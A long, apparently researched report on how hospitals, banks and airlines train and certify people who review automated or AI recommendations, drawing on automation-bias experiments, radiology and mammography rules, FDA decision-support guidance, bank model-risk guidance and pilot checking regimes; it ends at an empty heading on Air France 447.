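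The test should include some kinds of error that the course didn't cover. If reviewers improve only on the kinds they practised, as the spacecraft experiments suggest, the hospital will know which lessons to add. The test should also include many correct recommendations in areas where the model is weak. A reviewer who has learned that the model does poorly on wrists could score well on wrist errors by rejecting every wrist recommendation, and only the cases where the model is right about a wrist would reveal this.

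The hospital should also record how many people dropped out of each group, since a course will look more effective than it is if its weakest trainees leave. Asking trainees whether they feel more competent cannot replace these checks. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' self-reported knowledge and use of AI had almost no relation to how well they did when tested.

A test on the last afternoon of the course can measure only what people have just learned. Clerc's pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and the students in Berlin took theirs within hours. The hospital should repeat the test with new cases after a few months, before the waiting group takes the course. By then, skills may have faded, and a reviewer may have seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row.

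## How medicine qualifies people who review AI findings

The main US schemes in radiology either qualify doctors to read images or set standards for running AI, and none tests whether a doctor will reject wrong AI advice. Hospitals would have less training to do if new reviewers arrived with a qualification showing they could catch a model's errors. Radiology would be a likely field for one, because its members face strict entry requirements and already use AI widely. Tessa Cook, who chairs the informatics commission of the American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional society, writes that nearly 90% of surveyed members use some form of AI in their practice.

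### What a mammogram reader must prove

The United States regulates the people who read mammograms unusually closely, under the Mammography Quality Standards Act. According to eCFR's *Quality standards*, the government's online copy of the rules, a doctor needs the following before reading mammograms independently:

- a state medical licence;
- certification by an approved specialty board, or at least three months of formal training in mammography;
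- 60 hours of medical education in mammography;
- 240 examinations read under supervision, normally within the previous six months.

After that, the doctor has to read at least 960 examinations every two years and complete 15 education credits every three years. Doctors who read too few must return to supervised reading before they can work alone again. A doctor also needs eight hours of training before reading images from a new type of mammography. The rules for readers do not require such training for new AI software that marks those images.

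Apart from any specialty board exam, these requirements measure education and practice, not accuracy. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed them in the Federal Register (1996), it acknowledged that there was no national standard or continuing competency test for reading mammograms, but wrote that minimum training and experience would help make readings reliable.

The rules require an annual audit of results. For each reader, the facility calculates the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women screened, the percentage of women recalled for more imaging, and the percentage of positive findings that turned out to be cancer. The audit rules set no pass mark for any of these figures.

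The audit can't show how well a reader catches an AI tool's misses, because there are too few of them. Suppose five women in 1,000 have cancer and the tool misses one cancer in ten. A doctor who reads the minimum number of mammograms will see such a miss about once every four years. If the doctor's hit rate on these cancers fell from 71% to 39%, as the median did in Taib's experiment, their overall detection rate would drop by only 0.16 cancers per 1,000 women. Nobody would notice that in one reader's annual figures, especially if the tool also helped the reader find other cancers.

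Facilities could make the audit more useful at little cost by recording what the AI marked on each mammogram. They already follow up positive findings, and must re-examine a patient's earlier mammograms if they later learn of a cancer. With the AI's marks on record, they could count the cancers it missed and see how many of those their readers caught. A large facility could then estimate a hit rate for its readers as a group, though probably not for each reader.

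### An exam in reading chest X-rays

The B Reader programme directly tests how well doctors read chest X-rays. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) uses it to certify doctors who classify X-rays of workers exposed to dust, such as coal miners. These classifications are mainly for health surveillance, research and compensation claims, and a different doctor may make the clinical diagnosis.

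Candidates have four hours to classify 72 images and another 20 minutes for multiple-choice questions. NIOSH grades them in five areas:

- the concepts behind the classification;
- image quality;
- small opacities, which are small shadows on the lungs;
- large opacities;
- abnormalities of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

Candidates must pass all five, so excelling at finding large opacities doesn't make up for missing small ones. A certificate lasts five years, and readers must pass the exam again before it expires to stay certified.

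The exam is better evidence of skill than a count of past readings, but it measures agreement with experts rather than with biopsy results, because a group of experts classified the images to set the correct answers. Candidates also have more than three minutes per image and know they are being tested, so their results may not show how carefully they read on a busy afternoon.

NIOSH's description of the exam doesn't mention AI. Both schemes give some evidence that a doctor can reach a sound view alone, an ability that a reviewer needs. But neither shows whether the doctor would keep that view when software disagreed, and Dratsch's results suggest that experience doesn't guarantee that they would.

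### What radiologists should know about AI

In October 2025, four US imaging societies published a syllabus on AI, *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025). It lists separate competencies for people who use AI, buy it, advise on its development or build it. The competencies for users come under five headings: the properties of algorithms, their effective use, their limitations, their safe use, and the importance of user feedback.

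According to the syllabus, users should know that AI fails in ways that people don't, and that a new scanner or a different group of patients can suddenly make it worse. They should read the FDA labelling to find out what the tool is cleared to do, and know whom to contact if its performance drops. They should understand that a heat map added to a finished model may be less reliable than an explanation from a model designed to be explainable.

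The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) expects the syllabus to be a foundation for residency training and continuing education. RSNA deliberately doesn't prescribe a teaching method, and doctors can't pass or fail the syllabus. Kitamura and colleagues consider awareness of AI's unusual failures vital for reducing automation bias, but in experiments awareness alone has done little to reduce it. Teachers could make the syllabus more effective by adding practice on a particular tool's real errors.

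The ACR's practice parameter for imaging AI, which its council approved in May 2026, comes closer to defining a competent reviewer. The ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine define a "qualified end-user" as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI and has training in the particular model, including how to judge whether its output is valid. Such users should also know how the patient's characteristics, the scanner and the disease's prevalence affect the model's performance.

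This is a good definition, but the document doesn't explain how a practice should check whether someone meets it. It recommends documented training and a log of who has had it, records that can show attendance but not ability. The parameter is also voluntary, and the ACR says it is not meant to set a legal standard of care.

It also suggests that practices may track how often each user overrides the AI, to find users who need more training or models that perform poorly. A practice can't tell who needs help from the override rate alone, so it would also need to check a sample of the recommendations each person overrode and a sample of those they accepted.

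### Approving a facility or qualifying a person

The ACR's other AI programmes apply to facilities and their software. A practice can become an ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI). According to the ACR (2026), the programme guides practices in setting up a governance group, keeping an inventory of their AI tools, testing each tool locally before using it, and watching for declining performance.

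All of this helps reviewers. For example, local testing can reveal that a tool does badly on images from one scanner, and the practice can then warn its radiologists. But local testing evaluates the tool, and a practice could do it thoroughly while employing a radiologist who accepts whatever the tool recommends. An excellent reviewer may also work at a practice that allows too little time for each case. Patients need both a capable reviewer and a well-run facility, and approving one doesn't show that the other is adequate.

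| Scheme | What it applies to | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography rules for readers | A person | The doctor has had enough education and practice |
| B Reader certificate | A person | The doctor classified test images much as experts did |
| Practice parameter | Mainly a facility | Nothing by itself, since following it is voluntary |
| ARCH-AI | A facility | The practice has procedures for choosing and monitoring AI |
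| Assess-AI | AI tools in use at a facility | How often each tool agrees with radiologists' reports |

Assess-AI is a national registry that uses a language model to extract findings from radiologists' reports and compares them with the AI tool's output. Facilities can compare their results with those of other sites and investigate cases where the tool and the report disagree. This makes it practical to notice that a tool has changed without waiting for a biopsy.

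However, agreement can also rise because radiologists have become worse at catching errors. Suppose an AI tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists override 60% of its wrong results and 1% of its right ones. Their reports agree with the AI about 96% of the time. If they start to trust the tool more and override only 20% of its wrong results, agreement rises to about 98%, while the number of AI errors that reach the final report doubles from 20 to 40. Those errors don't show up as disagreements, so nobody has a reason to investigate them. (The problem arises only if radiologists see the AI's result before they finish their reports.)

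The ACR may add formal accreditation for AI. Cook writes that its council has approved exploring and developing a programme and that a committee is working on it. In a column for the ACR, the chair of its board more cautiously described a proposal to "potentially build" one. The programme would accredit practices, not certify individual radiologists, but it could require practices to test their radiologists.

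### Whether residency programmes and exams test AI review

There is little sign that training programmes test doctors on reviewing AI findings before they qualify. Since 2021, the United Kingdom's radiology curriculum has included critical appraisal of AI among the skills expected of trainees. Yet Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues (2025) report in *Radiology AI training and assessment* that no postgraduate medical exam or appraisal there assesses this skill. They add that supervisors are still learning about AI and may not feel able to judge a trainee's competence.

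How the United States qualifies radiologists to review AI findings is less clear. *Radiology Specialty Update*, by McKinney and Davis, describes recent changes at the body that accredits US residency programmes, including new rules on faculty qualifications and transfers, and a plan to track ten procedures that every radiologist should be able to perform, such as a lumbar puncture. None of the changes it describes concerns reviewing AI. The full residency requirements or the American Board of Radiology's exams may still cover it, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a newly certified radiologist has or hasn't been trained to review AI findings.

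Where radiologists do learn about AI, the teaching is mostly introductory. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, a review of research, found that in most studies, the teaching covered basic concepts and aimed to raise awareness.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest testing this skill in the part of the final UK exam where candidates now report on 25 X-rays. Examiners could show an AI's interpretation with some of the X-rays, make some of those interpretations wrong, and see whether candidates override them. They would keep AI out of an earlier test, which trainees take before they work on call, so that trainees first learn to read without it. This order makes sense, because a trainee who has always worked with AI may have no independent view to defend. But with 25 X-rays, the exam could include only a few AI errors. It could identify candidates who accept all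 of them, but it couldn't rank the rest precisely.

### When the FDA relies on the clinician's own review

US law gives the clinician's review an important role in deciding which software the FDA regulates. Under a law passed in 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. In the FDA's interpretation, the software:

1. doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart trace;
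2. works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines;
3. supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement;
4. lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that software meeting all four criteria is exempt from regulation as a device. A tool that looks for cancer on mammograms fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however well it explains its results. The fourth criterion matters for software such as a program that recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and recent hospital stays. If that program meets all four criteria, the doctor's review replaces the FDA's.

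The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, recommends that developers tell clinicians in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it did in validation studies. It also recommends that the software show anything relevant that is unknown about each patient, such as a missing test result.

The FDA assumes that clinicians who have this information and enough time will rely on their own judgement. That assumption is more realistic for some programs than others. In one of the FDA's examples, a program recommends treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a clinical guideline. A doctor can check each match against the patient's record, and explanations seem to work best when they make an answer easy to check.

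A prediction from a machine learning model is harder to check. A summary of the training data may help a doctor decide how far to trust the model in general, but it doesn't show whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. In Haag's meta-analysis, adding explanations to AI advice barely improved people's decisions on average. Most of those explanations differed from the documentation that the FDA recommends, so this is only indirect evidence against the assumption. Doctors in the traffic-light trial reasoned better when they saw accuracy information, which is some evidence for the assumption.

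The FDA recognises automation bias. It considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may therefore be exempt from regulation, while one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is not.

But extra time may protect patients less than this rule implies. The FDA cites only a 2004 conference paper for its claim that urgency increases automation bias. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* abandoned correct judgements about as often without time pressure as with it. The AI-trained doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice even though they had over 12 minutes per case.

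The 2026 guidance also makes the doctor's review more important in some cases. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public briefing, explains that software fails the third criterion if it gives one specific answer instead of options. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the software is wrong about that, the doctor will see a single wrong answer with no alternatives.

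Under the guidance, some developers may need to run usability tests, but they do not have to show that clinicians catch errors. Exempt software has met a legal definition, which does not prove that doctors can review it successfully. A hospital that buys such software should therefore ask for evidence that clinicians catch its errors, or run its own test with seeded errors.

### What a certificate in AI review would need

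A certificate in AI review could borrow from existing schemes such as the B Reader exam, which tests reading without AI, sets a separate pass mark for each important skill and has a fixed renewal date. The new exam would add cases with an AI result on the screen, and candidates would have to pass separately on findings the AI missed, findings it wrongly marked and results it got right.

A single national exam couldn't cover every product, so the certificate would probably need two parts. The first would test skills a doctor can take from job to job, such as reading without AI help and recognising common kinds of AI error. The second would cover the tool the doctor will actually use, and would expire when an update changed the tool's errors.

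The ACR already advises practices to test each AI tool on their own data before adopting it, and the local part of the readers' test can use the results. If a practice runs a tool on 200 past mammograms that showed cancer and the tool misses 20 of them, those 20 can go into the test. The practice should leave out any images that a candidate has already seen.

### The case against a certificate

The B Reader programme also shows the burdens a certificate can create. ACR's *Above Board* reports that a group spent three and a half years collecting images, creating a new exam and rewriting the study syllabus, and that later revisions introduced errors into the syllabus. NIOSH extended the certificate's term from four years to five partly because the number of B Readers was falling. Candidates have to take the exam in person, and only three places in the United States offer it.

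An exam of that size would also be imprecise. If its 72 images included 24 missed cancers, 24 false marks and 24 correct results, a candidate's rate on each group would have a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. A longer exam would be more precise but would take radiologists away from patients for longer, when the ACR already expects demand for imaging to grow at least as fast as the workforce. A shortage of certified readers could delay diagnoses, and the delays might do more harm than the AI errors the exam was meant to prevent.

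The tools may also change faster than exams can. Many current products mark a suspicious spot or move an urgent scan up the queue, but newer ones draft whole reports. Before the vote on the practice parameter, the ACR predicted that many radiologists would need to learn to proofread such drafts efficiently. A certificate based on marked images would be weak evidence that its holder could spot a missing sentence in a fluent report.

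Some people may also object that specialist training is enough. Radiologists spend years learning to read images and routinely check trainees' work, and a doctor who can find the cancer alone doesn't need a course to see that the software has missed it. Some evidence supports this view. In one breast screening study, second readers were better at correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI than from a colleague.

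But the readers in Taib's study were also experienced specialists, and the tool's misses still misled them. Specialist training therefore doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch a tool's misses, though there is also no evidence yet that a certificate would have helped these readers.

The strongest objections to testing readers apply to a national exam, and most of them don't apply to tests run by each practice. As a condition of its planned accreditation, the American College of Radiology could require practices to test their readers on each AI tool's known errors, and again after a major update. This would be cheaper than a national exam and easier to keep current. The main weakness is that a practice short of radiologists would have a reason to pass everyone, so an outside body would need to check the test cases and the pass mark.

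## How banks qualify people to challenge credit models and decisions

US bank supervisors have described what qualifies a specialist to check and challenge a credit model as a whole. Their description wasn't meant for the loan officer who decides whether to follow the model's recommendation on one applicant. Banks need both, and the two jobs take different skills.

A *validator* examines the model itself. They might find that it underestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people, and get the bank to restrict its use until the developers fix it. A *loan officer* or *underwriter* reviews individual recommendations, and might notice that the model scored one self-employed applicant on income from an unusually good month.

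| | Validator | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | The model | Its recommendation on one applicant |
| Evidence | Development data, code and results from thousands of loans | Payslips, bank statements and a conversation with the applicant |
| Power needed | To restrict the model or have it changed | To approve or decline against the recommendation |

Testing a model on 10,000 loans takes different skills from dealing with borrowers, and an excellent validator or loan officer may have only one set. A bank therefore can't cite its validation team as evidence that its loan officers catch errors.

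### Effective challenge

The standard for validators is *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them dealt with. It comes from the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) The two agencies wrote that effective challenge depends on:

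- *incentives*: validators should generally not have built the model, use it or have a stake in the verdict, and banks can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews;
- *competence*: they need technical knowledge, modelling skills and familiarity with the business that uses the model;
- *influence*: they need explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and a manager with enough standing to make sure that someone acts on their findings.

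The agencies also explained that a bank can't leave this job to the model's users, because they tend to concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay and are less likely to question an output that benefits them. For example, a sales team with a lending target has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many people.

The agencies suggested judging validators' influence by looking for past cases in which their findings led the bank to change a model or how it used one. Such cases are better evidence of influence than a job title. A bank could similarly check its loan officers' authority by counting how many of their overrides managers upheld on review.

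The 2011 guidance connected the two jobs through overrides. It advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track their results, because a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, often mean that the model needs revising. Someone who reviews all loan officers' overrides together can get a recurring mistake fixed in the model, while an officer who keeps correcting it helps only their own applicants.

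### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, to replace SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps effective challenge but describes it more briefly. The people who do it need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change.

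Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the agencies dropped their detailed advice on separate reporting lines, validators' pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. They also dropped the yearly review of every model, and the new guidance doesn't mention overrides.

The agencies' position on independence has changed less than it appears to have. They now write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises it, but in 2011 they already advised judging independence by actions and outcomes. They still warn about conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them.

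The new guidance also has less force. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas Orrick puts the earlier guidance's threshold at $1 billion. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring the new guidance, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

There are reasonable arguments for the revision. According to Orrick, banks had complained that supervisors applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially to small banks. A validator who no longer has to review a trivial model every year can also spend more time on the one used for mortgage decisions. But a bank can now stop tracking its overrides without contradicting the guidance.

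The agencies excluded generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can act by itself. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose controls under their general risk management. So the standard of effective challenge does not cover a language model that recommends declining a loan and writes a persuasive rationale, even though the evaluators at MIT Solve deferred more to recommendations that came with such rationales.

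In November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners evaluate these newer systems, including those that make credit decisions. It suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more direct human oversight and more independent validation. However, the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI in general.) As of July, the agencies still planned to ask banks how they use AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

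The OCC also withdrew an older bulletin that applied more directly to loan officers, along with SR 11-7, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). That bulletin, on credit scoring (OCC, 1997), told banks to review how overrides performed and listed excessive overrides among the problems OCC examiners had found. The FDIC (2024) gives its examiners similar advice on overrides, and its manual is not on Orrick's list of withdrawn documents.

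Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 creates a licence or an exam, so each bank decides who is qualified to validate a model. It could test candidates by giving them a model with known flaws. For example, the development data might include information that the bank recorded only after making the loan, or contain no borrowers from a region where the bank now lends. The model should also have some features that look odd but are sound, to identify candidates who object to everything.

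### What European law requires of the loan officer

European law comes closer to the loan officer's job, because it gives rights to the applicant. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions made "solely" by a computer that affect their legal position or matter to them about as much. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, can give their own side, and can contest the decision.

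In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score but not how it had weighed her data, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

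The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. They were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't have the information.

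An employee's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22. The case was about an outside agency, but its reasoning may apply more widely. Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

The ruling is less helpful for judging whether a loan officer is competent. The law firm TLT reads it as leaving a credit agency outside Article 22 when lenders don't give its score significant weight. But how often officers follow a score doesn't show how well they review it, and a bank could look less dependent on the score just by having them override it at random. Article 22 doesn't specify what the person who intervenes must know. (The AI Act will require competence from December 2027, without defining it.)

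The applicant's right to give their side may improve review more, because it can bring in evidence the model never had. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case before the same court, in which a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. Anyone who saw both the low monthly price and the good score would have had reason to question the refusal.

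The United Kingdom now has its own version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. To show that its officers' involvement is meaningful, a bank would do better to produce test results than a log of signatures.

### Whether overrides improve lending

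Loan officers can improve on a model's recommendation if they have information the model doesn't use. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with lenders who used another company's credit scores to make monthly decisions. A random half of them got a slider to adjust the score using their own judgement. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that when these lenders departed from the model's recommended credit line, late payments fell further and sales orders grew.

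These lenders may have been unusually well placed to use their discretion. They made credit decisions every month, so they could regularly see who paid and correct their mistakes. An officer who approves a five-year loan gets far less of this practice.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company whose loan officers see an AI recommendation before deciding on loans to small businesses. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more *soft information*, such as the story behind a lawsuit or a temporary shortage of cash. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. The researchers analysed the company's loan records and did not assign soft information at random, so other differences between the loans may explain part of the extra profit.

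Encouraging reviewers to disagree may also help. In a field experiment that Tian Lu discusses in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. By contrast, the lesson on ChatGPT's failures mainly made the Estonian students reject more right answers. The loan officers may have done better because they already knew how to check a loan application.

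But people often do worse than the software. In an experiment at a large car-loan company, *Rise of the Machines* found that loans underwritten by an algorithm made 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people, and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones. The experiment did not test overrides, but it suggests that a bank shouldn't let officers override a model just because a case is difficult.

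These findings are compatible if officers help mainly when they have information that the model lacks. A bank could therefore ask officers to justify each override with a fact that was missing from the model's data or wrong in it, rather than with a bad feeling.

An officer can also change the outcome without overriding the model, by manipulating the data entered into it. Slides for the car-loan study, *Rise of the Machines*, cite earlier research showing that loan officers have incentives to do this so that an application passes. The officer then appears in the record to have agreed with the model. To catch this, a bank has to compare the data officers entered with the applicants' documents.

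### Why a bank can't score many overrides

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends to them.

| Model recommends | Officer decides | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the applicant repays |
| Approve | Decline (override) | Nothing |
| Decline | Approve (override) | Whether the applicant repays |
| Decline | Decline | Nothing |

Suppose a loan earns €400 if the applicant repays it and loses €4,000 if they default. The model recommends approving 700 applicants, of whom 28 (4%) would default. Two officers each review all 700 files and decline 35.

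| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters declined | 5 | 2 |
| Good applicants declined | 30 | 33 |
| Effect on profit | +€8,000 | −€5,200 |
| Defaults among the 665 approved | 23 (3.5%) | 26 (3.9%) |

The first officer's overrides make money and the second's lose it. But the bank can see only the last row, where both officers have a lower default rate than the model would have had alone. The gap between the two officers' rates could easily be due to chance. If the bank rewards officers for low default rates, it will encourage them to decline too many people.

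Overrides in the other direction are only slightly easier to score. Suppose an officer approves 30 applicants whom the model would have declined, and three default. That 10% default rate is close to the one in 11 at which these loans break even, but with so few loans the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. Even a low rate wouldn't prove that the officer chose well, because the model's cut-off may have been too strict. In that case, the applicants the officer also declined might have repaid just as often.

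Validators face the same gap. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* explains that developers build scoring models from the records of people who got credit, so they must make assumptions about everyone else. Some large lenders have tried to fill the gap by approving all applicants for a short time, with low credit limits for those they would normally decline.

A bank could do this on a smaller scale with a random sample of the people its officers decline. If it gave 200 of them a €500 limit and 40 defaulted on the full amount, it would lose about €20,000 before interest and learn that the default rate for such applicants is probably between 15% and 26%. People may find €500 easier to repay than the loan they wanted, though, so the rate on full-sized loans could be higher. The bank would also be lending to people it believes can't afford to repay, which could harm them and may break rules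 on responsible lending.

### Testing loan officers anyway

Past loans with known outcomes are a cheaper source of test cases. The bank could choose 100 old loans with the same model score, 50 of which defaulted, and remove everything it recorded after the original decision. The officer then picks out the loans they would have declined. Because the scores are identical, the officer can only tell the good loans from the bad ones by reading the rest of the file.

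An officer who would decline 60% of the defaulters and 40% of the others has a d′ of about 0.5. With 100 files, that is only just distinguishable from guessing. Even a very good officer will be far from perfect, because some borrowers default for reasons no officer could have predicted, such as losing a job two years later.

This test also uses only files from people the bank once approved, so the results may not apply to applicants it would normally decline. Old files leave out the conversation in which an officer might learn why a customer missed three payments. The bank can add interview notes if it has them, but an officer whose strength is asking good questions will still score lower than they should.

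Testing reviewers with deliberately planted errors avoids the problem of luck. The bank might merge the records of two people with the same name, enter a monthly income as a yearly one, or show a settled debt as unpaid. If it plants errors in live work, it should use invented applicants so that no real applicant loses a loan because of a test.

For ordinary cases, the bank can use *blind second review*, in which a second officer decides the same case from the same file without seeing the model's recommendation or the first officer's decision. The sample should include recommendations that the first officer accepted as well as those they overrode. If second officers support 70% of the overrides but would also have overridden 40% of the recommendations that first officers accepted, the two groups are applying quite different standards.

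Blind review measures consistency, not accuracy. Two officers may agree because they are both right, or because they share a mistake or a prejudice.

### When the reviewer is the source of the bias

A trade article on BankersOnline gives an example of how a well-meant override can discriminate. A loan officer feels they know a 37-year-old white man and approves him although the model would decline him. The officer may never have thought about whether they would do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score, and each approval looks reasonable by itself.

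Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found this kind of bias in a Joint Research Centre experiment with hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was fair. They were more likely to accept it when it matched their own discriminatory preferences, especially a preference for people like themselves.

The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the European Commission, reported that participants "largely ignored AI advice", so over-reliance doesn't seem to have been the main problem. If each decision was a choice between two people, they would have agreed with the AI about half the time without looking at its advice. They used their own judgement, as reviewers should, but it was biased. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, so a reviewer who is free to override a model can undo some of the work that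 went into making it fair.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected experts to override virtually any model in some cases. That is more realistic than the advice in the BankersOnline article, which recommends stopping overrides on the grounds that a system that works shouldn't need them. Stopping them would leave nobody to correct the model's own errors, including discriminatory ones.

A bank can instead test its officers with pairs of files that are identical except for a name, gender or nationality. Each officer sees only one file from each pair, so the purpose isn't obvious. If officers approve 12% of low-scoring applicants from one group and 6% from the other, the bank needs about 360 files for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few officers could review that many test files, so the bank would have to pool the officers' results, and might learn that its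 team is biased without learning which officers are responsible.

A bank can get more data from real overrides by comparing how often officers override the same score for different groups. A gap between those rates is weaker evidence of bias, because the applicants may also differ in ways the score doesn't capture. The bank would then need to read the files to see whether officers asked each group the same questions and accepted the same answers.

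## How aviation trains and checks pilots who supervise automation

Airlines regularly put their pilots through simulated failures and stop anyone who can't cope from flying. Few banks or hospitals do the same with their reviewers. A pilot's job is somewhat different from a reviewer's, because an autopilot keeps flying until the pilot intervenes, while a credit score has no effect until someone acts on it. But both jobs involve watching a system that is nearly always right, and airlines have decades of experience in training people to do that.

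### Licence, type rating and repeated checks

An airline pilot needs a licence, which shows general competence, and a *type rating*, which covers one model of aircraft or a group of similar ones. To get a type rating, the pilot takes a course on that aircraft's systems and passes a practical test, usually in a simulator. The airline must then keep checking the pilot. The table gives the standard intervals for these checks under Part 121 of the US aviation regulations and the EU's rules on aircrew and air operations.

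| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Airline transport licence for both pilots, normally after 1,500 flying hours | Airline transport licence for captains, after 1,500 hours; co-pilots can start with less |
| Type rating | Both pilots; no expiry date, but the airline's checks must be current | Both pilots; expires after one year unless the pilot passes a check |
| Simulator, captain | Check every 12 months, plus a check or training session every 6 | Airline's check every 6 months |
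| Simulator, co-pilot | Check or training every 12 months; every 24, a check or a session that simulates a whole flight | Airline's check every 6 months |
| Check on a normal flight | Captains, every 12 months | Both pilots, normally every 12 months |

Regulators also allow alternatives. Many large US airlines use the Advanced Qualification Program, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a training cycle designed for the airline. European airlines can replace the six-monthly check with *evidence-based training*, in which instructors grade pilots on a set of competencies during realistic flights. Instructors grade manual flying and managing the automation separately, so skill at one can't hide a weakness in the other.

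Some training prepares pilots for automation that fails or misleads them. US airlines must have pilots practise flying by hand during departure, arrival and low-speed flight. Pilots must also practise handling unreliable airspeed readings and a full stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot who isn't flying has a legal duty to monitor.

Both pilots also take *crew resource management* training, which teaches junior pilots to challenge a captain and captains to listen. In Europe, the training must include monitoring and intervention, the use of automation, and the effects of surprise, and airlines must cover all the main topics every three years.

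### Whether a second person catches the error

In research funded by NASA, psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier tested whether a second pilot would catch some of what the first one misses. Skitka's report to the agency, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 144 students did a simple simulated flying task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

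On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. If the two members of a pair had searched independently, both would have missed only about 10% of the events, compared with the overall average of 31%. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected an improvement that large.

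Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, which made no significant difference either. What did help was telling people about automation bias:

| What the crew learned in training | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 64% |
| They must check it | 55% |
| They must check it, because people over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error | 43% |

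The difference between the last group and each of the others was statistically significant. This result is better than most for warnings, perhaps because the lesson described both errors and how to avoid them. But the group still followed more than two in five wrong instructions, and the lesson did not reduce omission errors. Skitka doesn't report whether the trained crews rejected more correct instructions.

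These pairs did not closely resemble an airline crew. The co-pilots had to solve 75 multiplication problems while monitoring, only the pilot could press the buttons, and neither had any training in challenging the other. A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center used real pilots and also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no one-person crews for comparison. In an earlier simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

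The student experiment shows that an organisation can't assume a second person will halve the errors, especially if both people are looking at the same aid and each can leave the checking to the other. It doesn't prove that co-pilots are useless. In another of Skitka's experiments, people who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors.

### Air France 447

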